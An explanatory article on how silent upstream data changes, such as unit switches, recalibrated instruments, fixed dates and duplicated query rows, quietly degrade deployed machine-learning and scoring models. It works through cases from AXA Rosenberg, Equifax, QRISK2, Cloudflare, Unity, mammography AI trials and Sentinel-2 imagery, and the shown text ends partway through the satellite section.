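# Silent upstream data changes and the safety of deployed AI models

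## What a silent upstream change is

A machine-learning model turns input values into a score, and people or software act on that score. The values may come from a blood analyser, a web form, another company's data feed or a table that a different team maintains. Any system, team, instrument or supplier whose output becomes a model's input, directly or after processing, is upstream of that model. A silent upstream change is a change in one of these sources that alters the inputs' values or meaning without raising an error. The model stays as its developers tested it, but its decisions can go wrong because the inputs no longer mean what they meant in the data used to build it.

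Such changes are routine. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes six recurring classes of failure in data pipelines, the chains of programs that carry data from source to use. In one class, upstream owners rename columns, drop them or change their data types, often without notice. Another includes changes in how a source system fills a field. The symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause.

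### One number on its way to a decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital runs a model that warns of kidney failure. One of the model's inputs depends on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A laboratory analyser measures how a blood sample absorbs light and converts the measurement into a concentration, 1.2 milligrams per decilitre. Laboratory software writes 1.2 into a database. Every hour, a query fetches each patient's newest value and their lowest value of the past year, which for this patient is 0.8. A short program divides the newest value by the lowest to get 1.5. This ratio is the feature, the input value that the model uses. The model combines it with age, blood pressure and other features and returns a score of 0.34. The score is above 0.30, the decision threshold above which the hospital acts, so the system sends an alert and a nurse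 goes to the bedside.

The number can change at nearly every step. The manufacturer may update the analyser's software, after which the same blood sample reads 1.1 and the ratio drops to about 1.4. A database engineer may shorten the look-back from a year to a week. If a patient has been ill for ten days, the lowest value on file is then already high, and the ratio falls towards 1. Or the laboratory may switch to micromoles per litre, which turns 1.2 into 106. Dividing 106 by an old baseline of 0.8 gives a ratio of about 133. A year later, the old values have dropped out of the look-back, both numbers arrive in the new unit, and the ratio is correct again, although nobody fixed the fault. The threshold is still 0.30, which the hospital chose for scores computed from the old ratios.

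None of this stops a program. Software raises an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as when a table is missing or the code gets a word where it needs a number. Here every division works, and a model will return a score for any set of numbers of the right type and count. In *Auto-Validate by-History*, a study of data pipelines at Microsoft, Tu, He and colleagues (2023) likewise note that when units change or the number of empty values rises, the models downstream keep running without an error message and probably produce inaccurate predictions.

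Division of labour adds to the problem because model developers do not control all the data their models use. At Meta, a single dataset can hold tens of thousands of features, and Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* that bugs outside the developers' control almost always corrupt some of them. They also report that models tolerate much of this corruption, and that accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant feature breaks. A silent change is therefore not always dangerous, and identifying the dangerous ones takes separate work.

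### A change in the world or a change in the record

A dataset's distribution is how often each value or combination of values occurs in it. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to build a model and the inputs it now receives. In practice, engineers compare a recent batch of data with a reference batch. They know the true outcomes for the reference batch but often not for the recent one.

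Two quite different events can produce a shift. If a hospital's patients get older and their average age rises from 58 to 63, the world has changed. If the average jumps from 58 to 696, the patients are the same and the ages now arrive in months. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, build their method on this separation. With T for the true value and R for the recorded one, the idea fits in one line:

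P(R) = Σ P(R | T = t) · P(T = t), summed over all true values t

The last factor describes the population, and the factor before it describes how the instrument, database and code record the data. Silent upstream changes are changes in this recording factor. Monitoring covers only the left-hand side, which changes when either factor changes.

Ages in months are easy to spot. Leest and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them really will leave. Or a join, the step that matches rows in two tables through a shared identifier, may have failed. The program then finds no listening events for some users and fills in zero, although those users are as active as ever. The recorded numbers can look alike in both cases.

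Guessing the wrong source of a change can make estimates of a model's performance less accurate. Leest and colleagues simulated both events and estimated the model's current F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using the new outcomes. One method assumed that the population had changed, the other that only the recording had. When listening habits had really changed, the population method missed the true score by 0.01 on average and the recording method by 0.41. When the researchers instead set the activity figures of a random half of the records to zero, the population method missed by 0.16 and the recording method by 0.05. Assuming that the score had not moved gave errors of 0.12 in the first simulation and 0.09 in the second, so in both cases the wrong method was less accurate than assuming no change. These are simulated faults in one prediction task, so the sizes of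 the errors will not carry over to other systems, but the reason for the failure is general.

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose a sensor reading equals a true quantity, on average 0, plus some noise. Later the readings average 2, with the same spread as before. If the sensor is stable, the true quantity now averages 2, and the best estimate from a reading z is z/2 + 1. If a given reading still implies what it used to, the quantity averages 1 and the best estimate is z/2. We can add a third case, which matters most here, in which the quantity has not changed but the sensor now adds a constant 2 to every reading. The quantity still averages 0, and the best estimate is z/2 − 1. For a reading of 2, the three estimates are 2, 1 and 0. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the sensor, because the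 readings are statistically identical in all three cases and collecting more of them would not help.

Medical imaging has its own names for the distinction. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses "population shift" when the people differ, for example in age or diet, and "acquisition shift" when the scanner or imaging protocol differs. Both occur when a model trained on older patients in a high-resolution research scanner is used on younger patients in an ordinary clinical scanner. Population shift can be fairly benign. Castro and colleagues argue that where the image determines the answer, a sound model remains valid for the new population as long as the training data covered people like them. This argument relies on recorded values keeping their meaning, so it fails when the recording changes. If a hospital starts recording age in months instead of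 years, for example, 480 changes from an impossible age to the age of a forty-year-old.

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses "measurement shift" for cases in which restoring the old features is enough to restore performance, so the model has nothing new to learn. The simplest example is a field that changes from years to months, which can be divided by twelve. But if the change destroys information, as when a failed join overwrites a user's listening history with zero, the old values can't be recovered from the new ones and the data has to be repaired at the source.

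Deliberate manipulation of inputs, by fraudsters or spammers for instance, is a different problem, although some of the same checks help against both.

### Kinds of silent change

The usual first defence is a schema, a formal description of the fields in a piece of data and the type of each, such as whole number, decimal, text or date. A type check compares incoming data with the schema. The table shows how a type check handles eight common kinds of silent change, with a made-up or simplified example of each.

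| Kind of change | Example | Does a type check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or scale | Age arrives in months, so 40 becomes 480 | No |
| Constant offset | A scale with a displaced zero point adds 2 kg to every weight | No |
| Recalibration | New analyser software reports 1.1 for a sample that used to read 1.2 | No |
| Changed code list | A form replaces "male" and "female" with "Male", "Female" and three new options | Only if the schema also lists the permitted values |
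| New meaning of a missing value | Zero late payments used to mean a clean record and now also means that no record exists | No |
| Wrong reference date | A program calculates age on the date of the last file update, not on the day of the decision | No |
| Duplicated or dropped rows | A repeated upload enters every purchase twice, and a customer's spending doubles | No |
| Changed text format | Language codes change from "en-gb" to "en-GB" | Only if the new text no longer fits the declared type, as when a date becomes unreadable |

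These kinds of change overlap. A recalibration changes how an instrument or its software turns a measurement into a number, and the result may be an offset, a change of scale or a nonlinear change. It has its own row because the new values are often more accurate than the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists confusing Celsius with Fahrenheit alongside blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts. That confusion combines a change of scale with an offset of 32 degrees.

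Experienced teams also make unit errors. Tu and colleagues cite one from Google's search ranking, where the unit for a web page's age changed from days to hours. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on Amazon's data-checking tool, describes accidental changes in a feature's scale as hard to detect. It also warns about the default values that programs substitute for missing entries, since a badly chosen default can shift the predictions.

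The changed code list, an example from Yan's *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning*, shows how an error can go unnoticed when each component works as its makers intended. The database accepts the new gender options as valid text, but the program that prepares the features does not recognise them and turns them into empty values. The developers made the model robust to empty values, so it keeps running without any information about gender.

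Changes of text format can be just as slight. In *Auto-Validate*, Song and He (2021) mention the switch from "en-us" to "en-US". A person would hardly notice it, but a program that compares exact text treats "en-US" as a new language. A reference date can become wrong without anyone editing the data. When a scheduled update stops running, the pipeline keeps serving an old copy of the table, and every "last 30 days" figure in it grows more out of date.

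So a type check misses nearly all changes of this kind, and what it does catch is partly luck. If the schema declares a field as a whole number, the check will reject 1.2, so it may catch a switch from micromoles to milligrams. It usually won't catch the reverse switch, since most software accepts 106 where it expects a decimal. Loose limits can miss these changes too, because a rule that age must not be negative accepts 480 months. Shankar and colleagues call schema validation "necessary but not sufficient", observing that most machine-learning pipelines have some of it and still suffer many corruptions. Type checks deal with what Yan calls structural drift, where the form of the data changes, rather than semantic drift, where the form stays the same and the meaning changes.

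### Training-serving skew

Developers must compute each feature both for the historical records used to train the model and for each new case once the model is in use, a phase called serving. They often use separate programs for the two, because training processes millions of records in one batch while serving handles requests one at a time. If the training program counts a borrower's late payments over the past 365 days and the serving program counts them since 1 January, the same feature name refers to different quantities in training and serving.

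This is a case of training-serving skew. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, defines the term as a difference between a model's performance during training and during serving. It can come from a discrepancy between the two pipelines, a change in the data between training and use, or a feedback loop in which the model's output influences its later inputs. The late-payment mismatch may have existed since the first day, without any upstream change. A silent change creates skew later, by making the serving data differ from the data the developers used.

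A silent change can also spoil the training data. Yan describes a model that estimates a patient's hospital bill at admission, using the number of days the admitting doctor expects the patient to stay. Someone then overwrites that database column with the number of days the patient actually stayed. The column keeps its name and type, and its values remain plausible. A model trained on it gives the length of stay a high weight but does badly in use, where it still receives the doctor's estimate. Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the change improves the test results.

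Zinkevich's guide proposes testing whether the model gives exactly the same result for the same example in training and in serving. A discrepancy probably indicates an engineering error. The guide also advises saving the features at serving time and training later models on that log, which removes discrepancies caused by differences between the training and serving code. Neither measure protects against a change further upstream. If the laboratory switches units before either program reads the value, both programs compute the same wrong ratio, the test passes, and the next model is trained on the wrong ratio from the log.

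Shankar and colleagues describe an app release with broken audio, which corrupts every feature that depends on sound. Fixing such a bug often takes longer than the interval between retrainings, so the model learns from the corrupted records. The validation data, which engineers hold back to test a new version, are probably corrupt in the same way, so the new version passes. Once somebody repairs the audio, performance drops again.

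### Origins of the concern

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) already discussed how a repair can do harm. Technical debt is software engineers' metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts create later, and the paper, written at Google, argued that machine learning incurs it in places where programmers do not usually look. It calls the present problem an unstable data dependency, meaning an input signal whose behaviour changes over time. The signal may come from another model that its owners keep updating, or from a lookup table that somebody recalculates. It may also belong to a different team from the one that owns the model using it, and that team can publish an update at any moment.

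One example is an input that was miscalibrated from the start. The model has probably fitted to the error, so a silent correction upstream suddenly affects it. The supplier sees the correction as an improvement and has no reason to warn anyone.

Sculley and colleagues also explain why ordinary software practice did not close this gap. When one piece of code depends on another, compilers and similar tools can trace the link. Comparable tools for data were rare, so long chains of data dependencies could grow unmapped. The values passed along these chains are mostly bare numbers, with no label showing what they represent. Where access to a system's output is open, other teams may start using it without telling its owners, who then don't know whom to warn before changing it.

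## Failures caused by mismatched units, code edits and database changes

### Decimals and percentages at AXA Rosenberg

A missing unit conversion cost clients of AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in California, about $217 million between 2007 and 2009. The firm settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), neither admitting nor denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). Its quantitative model used formulas that its designers wrote, but it depended on its inputs just as a learned model does, and it picked investments largely without human involvement.

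The model had three parts. The first rated companies on their earnings and valuation. The second, the risk model, estimated the risks of individual stocks and also "common factor" risks, which many stocks share because they belong to the same industry or country or have similar price-to-earnings ratios. The third, an optimiser, balanced the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 AXA Rosenberg put a new version of its risk model into use, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimiser. Some components of the risk model sent their figures as decimals and others as percentages, but the code did not convert the decimals to percentages. The optimiser would therefore treat a 5 percent risk sent as 0.05 as a hundred times smaller than one sent as 5. The common factor risks shrank in this way, and the SEC found that the error had in effect removed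 them from the model.

An optimiser that assigns almost no risk to concentrating on one industry will do little to avoid it. Clients complained that their portfolios held too much of certain industries and performed badly. The SEC put the damage at $216,806,864 across 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. That figure is an estimate, and another reasonable method would have given a different total. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that the firm hired, estimated how much extra common factor risk each portfolio might have carried in each month and how that affected its return, then assumed that the client would have reinvested the difference.

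The error lasted about two and a half years. Before the launch, the firm tested the new risk model and ran simulations, but nobody independently checked the linking code, and the simulations did not reveal the mistake. The SEC does not explain why they didn't. A likely reason is that the optimiser kept producing complete, ordinary-looking portfolios, and a somewhat disappointing simulated return would not suggest that a factor of a hundred was missing.

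An employee discovered the error in June 2009 while working on the model's next release. He compared its results with those of the version in use, noticed unexpected differences, and traced them to the missing conversion. He wanted to fix it at once. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had written the original model, told the employees to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the new version was ready.

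Meanwhile the firm told clients that market volatility explained their poor returns. A team in London, which had been testing the model because of the complaints, had nearly found the cause by August, and employees admitted the error to the team in early September. The firm corrected its US portfolios that month and the rest by early November. In October a director asked Rosenberg about the model's performance, and he replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error only in late November, from an employee who felt obliged to report it. AXA Rosenberg informed the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day the agency's examiners arrived at its offices, and told its clients two weeks later. It paid a $25 million penalty on top of the compensation. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry.

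### A fixed date at Equifax

Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus, sells credit scores to lenders. Its software first turns a person's credit history into "attributes", such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. A scoring model, such as one of the widely used FICO models, then uses these attributes as features to calculate a score.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on the server that does this work. From then on, certain date-dependent attributes used a fixed date instead of the current one, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025). The CFPB describes the cause as "test code" in a live system. Programmers often fix the date in a test so that the same input always gives the same answer, which may explain the fixed date.

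The order does not give the date, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose the server's date was fixed at 1 October 2021, and a borrower had missed a payment in November 2020. On 1 April 2022, that missed payment is about 17 months old, so a count of missed payments over the past year should be 0. Measured from 1 October 2021, it is less than a year old, so the count is 1. The scoring model accepts either count and gives the borrower a lower score when the count is 1. The error can also help borrowers. A payment missed in January 2022 falls after the server's date, so a count looking back from October 2021 would omit it.

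Equifax's own analysis showed that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 lost 25 points or more. The effect on them is much less certain, but the CFPB concluded that thousands may have received worse credit terms. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026), even a small change can matter to an applicant near a lender's cutoff, though lenders also consider much besides the score. Equifax also sold some of the incorrect attributes directly, so this upstream change may have caused other companies' models to produce wrong scores even though those companies had changed nothing.

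The fault lasted 22 days, until 8 April. The CFPB does not explain how Equifax noticed it. Equifax publicly confirmed the problem only in August 2022, according to AJC's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026), and has always maintained that the information in people's credit reports was unaffected. This fits the CFPB's account of the fixed date. It also helps explain why outsiders could hardly have spotted the fault, since borrowers who checked their own credit reports would have found every entry correct.

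A separate coding error that same month did reach the files, duplicating entries for disputed debts in 46,400 people's records. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April, which stopped new errors but left the existing duplicates in the data. It did not finish removing them until at least November, and in the process it found another 10,000 duplicates dating back as far as January 2020.

The lawsuit over the fixed date is still before a court in Atlanta. In August 2026 lawyers for the people affected filed a $100 million settlement, which they called the largest class-action settlement ever under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on the accuracy of credit information. The judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). According to Levine (2026), in *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement*,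 people can file claims until 28 December 2026, the plaintiffs expect payments of roughly $95 to $280 each, and the final hearing is on 22 January 2027. Equifax denies any wrongdoing.

The settlement covers about four million people, far more than the 600,000 in the CFPB's order, because it includes everyone for whom Equifax reported a score or attribute with any error. The measured size of the failure therefore depends heavily on which errors are counted. Equifax stresses that fewer than 300,000 people had a score change of 25 points or more, a count that presumably includes increases.

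### Mistranslated diagnoses in English general practice

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. English general practitioners used it for decisions such as whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Many used a version that the company TPP had built into SystmOne, its patient records software. That version could fill in inputs from the patient's record, which saved typing but also caused problems.

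Doctors record diagnoses as standard codes. QRISK2 used a list called Read 2, and SystmOne used another called CTV3. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) traces the fault to some clinical codes that were missing from the tool before it became part of SystmOne, and to further errors introduced in translating between the two lists. So a condition in the patient's record might never reach the formula, or the formula might receive the wrong one.

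The formula itself worked. According to NHS England's letter to the practices, printed in Pulse's *In full*, scores were right if the doctor had cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details and history by hand. The online version of QRISK2 was also unaffected. Only the automatic route from the record gave wrong answers, so the fault lay in translating the record into the calculator's inputs. Unlike the other failures described here, this one did not begin with a change to a working system. The mismatch between development and use apparently existed from the day TPP connected the calculator to patient records.

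TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Some scores were too high and others too low, mostly by a small amount. The medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to these patients to be low. The exceptions were patients whose scores fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. National guidance recommended statins above a ten-year risk of 10 percent (20 percent before 2014) if lifestyle changes did not help. A patient with a true risk of 10.4 percent and a displayed risk of 9.7 percent could therefore miss out on the drug.

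It was hard to work out afterwards who had been harmed. TPP's corrected software calculated each patient's risk from current data, so a higher score could reflect the old error or just the patient being several years older. Patients who had started statins because of an inflated score were even harder to assess. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so nobody could reconstruct what their score would have been without treatment. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this to them and let them choose whether to stay on the drug or try stopping it.

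Scores dating back to 2009 were in doubt, so the fault had lasted about seven years. TPP found it in April 2016 and reported it to the national body for health data. The MHRA learned of it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice, a magazine for practice managers. The MHRA had TPP switch off the calculator until the company had corrected the translation, and announced the repair in June. Neither NHS England's letter nor the MHRA's statement explains what prompted TPP to check the calculator. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the regulator would also examine whether the tool should have stayed in use for so long.

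### Duplicate rows at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network through which many websites receive their traffic. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to give every incoming request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or an automated program sent it. Website owners can set rules that block likely bots. The model reads its list of features from a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes.

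At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers began to change permissions in that database. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. The database presents its tables at two levels. One, named `default`, gives access to the data of the whole cluster of machines, and another, named `r0`, holds the underlying tables on the individual machines. Before the change, a user who asked for a description of a table saw only the `default` level. Afterwards the user saw both. The query behind the feature file read, without its final sorting instruction:

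`SELECT name, type FROM system.columns WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'`

The query requested the name and type of every column in any table called `http_requests_features`. It did not include a condition such as `AND database = 'default'`, which had not been needed while only one database was visible. When the `r0` tables became visible too, the query also returned their columns, and the feature file filled up with duplicates. Each row accurately described a real column, and the permissions worked as the engineers intended. The failure came from the query's unstated assumption that only one database would be visible.

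The software that reads the file reserves memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the bad file exceeded it. (Doubling 60 gives only 120. Cloudflare writes that the rows "more than" doubled and does not explain the remaining gap.)

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles web traffic, to a new one, and the two versions reacted differently to the same file. The new proxy hit the limit, had no code for handling that error, and crashed, so visitors to the affected websites got error pages. The old proxy reported no error, but it failed to calculate the bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real people, while customers who did not use it in their rules noticed nothing.

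The old proxy failed silently because the blocking rules treated zero like any other number and acted on it. If every customer had still been on the old version, Cloudflare would probably have learned of the problem from website owners rather than from its own alarms. Instead, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, less than half an hour after the change, and engineers began to investigate a minute later.

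Cloudflare first suspected an attack, partly because its network kept failing and recovering, which is very unusual for an internal error. This happened because the permissions change was reaching the database machines gradually. Every five minutes the query ran on a machine, and it produced a bad file if that machine had the change and a good one if it did not. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down. The page runs on other companies' machines and shares nothing with Cloudflare's network, so its failure suggested that somebody was targeting both. The company had also recently seen a series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic from many machines at once.

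The first visible symptom was also misleading. A storage service that depends on the proxy was returning errors, and engineers spent the early part of the incident trying to restore it. At 13:05 they moved that service and a login service back to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage even though the older version had the same bad file. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an earlier, correct file was in place across the network and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

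### Bad training data at Unity

Unity, which makes software for building games and sells advertising inside them, told investors in May 2022 that part of its training data had lost its value, partly because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer (*Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks*, 2022). The remarks do not describe what was wrong with the data, so it is unclear what kind of change caused the problem.

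Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million for 2022, only part of which came from the bad data. The estimate also covers a separate platform fault that had made its ad-targeting tool less accurate, and the delayed launch of several products while staff repaired the damage. Advertising revenue slowed in February and March after a strong January, and Unity did not expect to recover fully until about the fourth quarter. Deleting bad records does not change a model already trained on them. Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain the models and then wait for customers to increase their spending.

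### What the cases share

At AXA Rosenberg, in SystmOne and at Cloudflare, the fault lay where one component passed data to another. The risk model, the patient record and the database each delivered what their makers intended, but the receiving component relied on an assumption that nobody had stated in a form a computer could check. These assumptions concerned the unit, the code list and the number of visible databases, respectively. Tests of either component alone would have passed. Equifax was the exception because the error was in the code that computed the attributes, though the scoring models that received the results were again working normally.

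How long a fault lasted had little to do with how hard it was to repair. It depended mainly on whether anything visibly broke.

| Case | Fault began | Noticed | Repaired | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | April 2007 | June 2009 | September to November 2009 | April 2010, to clients |
| SystmOne | 2009 | April 2016 | By June 2016 | May 2016, to doctors |
| Equifax | 17 March 2022 | By 8 April 2022 | 8 April 2022 | August 2022, publicly confirmed |
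| Cloudflare | 18 November 2025, 11:05 | 11:31 | 14:30 | Same day |

A simple comparison could reveal either of the two longest-running faults. AXA Rosenberg found its error as soon as somebody compared two versions of the model. A doctor using SystmOne could have typed in a few patients' histories on screen and compared the results with the automatic scores, but doctors have no reason to recalculate a score that looks reasonable.

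These cases are not a representative sample of all such failures, because a failure enters the public record only if somebody notices and discloses it. AXA Rosenberg's employees noticed their error but kept it secret for months. It came out only after one of them told the chief executive and an SEC examination was about to begin. The SEC (2012) later credited a former senior executive of the firm with substantial cooperation in its investigation. The other organisations had to answer to a medical regulator, a consumer regulator, investors, or customers who were seeing error pages. A shop whose recommendation model receives prices in the wrong currency for a month has no comparable reason to tell anyone.

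The number of failures behind the public cases depends on how often organisations notice and disclose them. To use invented numbers, if organisations notice half of their silent input failures and disclose a tenth of those, five public cases correspond to 100 failures. If they notice a fifth and disclose one in a hundred of those, the same five cases correspond to 2,500. We cannot tell from the public cases which total is closer to the truth, because a failure that nobody noticed leaves no record to count.

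The mix of cases is probably also skewed toward obvious failures, because people nearly always notice a crash but often miss a misplaced decimal point. The durations are unreliable too. TPP eventually found the fault that had lasted seven years, but faults that are still running have no end date to record. Others disappear without being repaired, like the unit error in the kidney example.

Even for the known cases, the figures come mostly from the organisations responsible. Cornerstone worked for AXA Rosenberg, TPP counted its own affected patients, and Unity estimated its own losses. Regulators and courts adopted many of these figures, since outsiders rarely have the data to produce their own. Levine explains that the Equifax settlement covers only reports that the company flagged in its review after the incident. Anyone whose wrong score the review missed is left out of the count and has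 no claim to a payment.

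## Failures caused by recalibrated instruments

An instrument upgrade can harm a model even when everyone involved does their job well. For example, people get better readings when a manufacturer reduces the noise in X-ray images, or when a space agency finds a way to store measurements it used to throw away. But a model fitted to the old readings, including their errors, may make worse decisions with the new ones.

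People cope with recalibration better than models do because they rarely depend on absolute values. A radiologist looks for shapes and for contrasts between neighbouring tissues, and will still recognise a tumour in a slightly brighter image. An image model computes its score from the pixel values, so unless its training images also varied in brightness, a change the radiologist barely notices can shift every patient's score.

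Even a small shift in scores can matter near a threshold. Suppose a screening programme examines 1,000 women and recalls those who score above 0.30. Among the women without cancer, 60 score above 0.30 and another 100 score between 0.25 and 0.30. An upgrade then adds 0.05 to every score, so the programme recalls 160 women without cancer instead of 60. Developers often judge such models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. The AUC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the upgrade preserves.

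### Mammograms after a software update

In the UK, two readers usually examine each mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel may decide. Several companies offer AI systems that could replace one of the two readers. In 2023, researchers in Aberdeen published a test of one such system, Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. They tested it on images that the screening programme in Grampian, Scotland, had already collected and read. Neither the readers nor the patients saw Mia's output, so it did not affect who was recalled.

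The study covered 55,916 screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019, by women aged about 50 to 70. The human readers had recalled women after 5.0 percent of these visits. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia scores each case between 0 and 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold for a recall was 0.1117. Kheiron ran the software without access to the patients' outcomes, and academic researchers assessed the results.

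With the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3 percent of the researchers' 45,444 test cases. This was partly due to a mismatch that had existed from the start. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on this model of machine. The researchers therefore gave Kheiron a separate set of Grampian cases, which the company used to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938.

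The new threshold exposed another problem. Mia's recall rate jumped abruptly on four of the five machines, at a different time for each, although Mia itself had not changed. The technical information stored with every image showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old version throughout.

| | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
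|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| Share of screen-detected cancers the first reader flagged | 85.4% | 87.9% |

Mia's recall rate roughly tripled, while the human readers did at least as well as before. The update contained several image enhancements, and the researchers did not establish which ones affected Mia. They could link the jump to the update with some confidence because the four machines received it at different times, which made it easier to rule out a change in the patients or in the clinic's routine.

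Kheiron then calculated one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0 percent of the test cases and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. The first human reader had flagged 261 of those cancers and recalled 5.4 percent of the cases. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a woman has been given the all-clear.

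At the preset threshold, Mia would have flagged 298 of the 303 cancers. The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls, but Mia missed 21 more cancers. Its recall rate was still above 9 percent, the limit that UK screening standards set for the programme as a whole. These figures come from one product in one region, and some of the study's authors worked for Kheiron.

In Grampian, the update raised the scores. An update that lowered them would probably be more dangerous, because a clinic notices a sharp rise in recalls within weeks, whereas a missed cancer may stay hidden until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening three years later.

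### Google's system in London

A larger study found a similar problem with another company's AI system. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women, most of whom attended screening in 2015 and 2016. They then connected it to the live systems of two London screening services with 12 sites in total, where it processed 9,266 cases from late November 2023 to early February 2024. The system's answers did not affect anyone's care during this trial run.

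Kelly and colleagues set a threshold for each service using historical data. After about two weeks, they found the AI's recall rate far too high compared with the first human reader's and raised the thresholds.

| | AI, initial threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

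The target was an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 reached that target exactly, but service 2 was still more than 5 points above it. The AI ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 both on the old mammograms and in the trial. As in the invented example, a developer who monitored only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong.

Excess recalls would have added to the readers' workload even if human readers had overruled every one. When the AI and a human reader disagree, the case goes to arbitration, which according to Kelly and colleagues takes an average of 132 seconds of reading time, compared with 25 seconds for an ordinary reading.

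The study suggests three causes for the shift: screening services had introduced newer machines since 2016, the human readers had become more selective, and the mix of cases had changed. The newer machines are probably the main reason for the AI's high initial recall rate. More selective readers widen the gap between people and the AI, but they cannot raise the AI's rate, because it works only from the images. The change in case mix the study describes, a higher share of cancers, came in the trial's second period, after the problem had appeared.

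The older mammograms also suggest that the recall rate depends on the machine. The AI recalled 6.3 percent of women on images from Hologic's older Lorad Selenia and 10.9 percent on images from the newer Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian. The higher rate is close to the initial rates in London. Kelly and colleagues describe the difference as a doubling, though it is a factor of about 1.7. The comparison is also between different groups of women, only 4,692 of whom were examined on the newer machine, so it roughly estimates the machine's effect but does not isolate it. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate shifts, while larger changes in imaging may require retraining.

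### An offset in satellite images

Few people outside the clinics would have known about the changes that affected the two mammography systems. By contrast, the European Space Agency (ESA) announced months in advance that it would change the pixel values in images from its Sentinel-2 satellites, which are used to make many maps of crops, forests and land use.

Each pixel in a Sentinel-2 image has a reflectance value for each of several bands, or ranges of wavelength, such as red and near-infrared. Reflectance is the share of incoming light that the ground reflects. To save space, ESA stores it as a whole number, so 0.05 becomes 500, and uses 0 to mean that there is no data. This format had no room for negative values, which can occur over very dark surfaces when software corrects for the atmosphere. ESA cut these values off and lost the information in them.

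From 25 January 2022, ESA solved this by adding 1,000 to every stored value. Clerc (2022), in *Level 2A Data Quality Report*, gives the new conversion, in which the offset is −1,000 and the divisor is 10,000:

reflectance = (stored value + offset) / divisor = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000

Before that date, users divided by 10,000. A program that still does so runs without an error and returns reflectances that are 0.1 too high.

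Many models use these values through the vegetation index, which compares near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, with red light, which they absorb:

index = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

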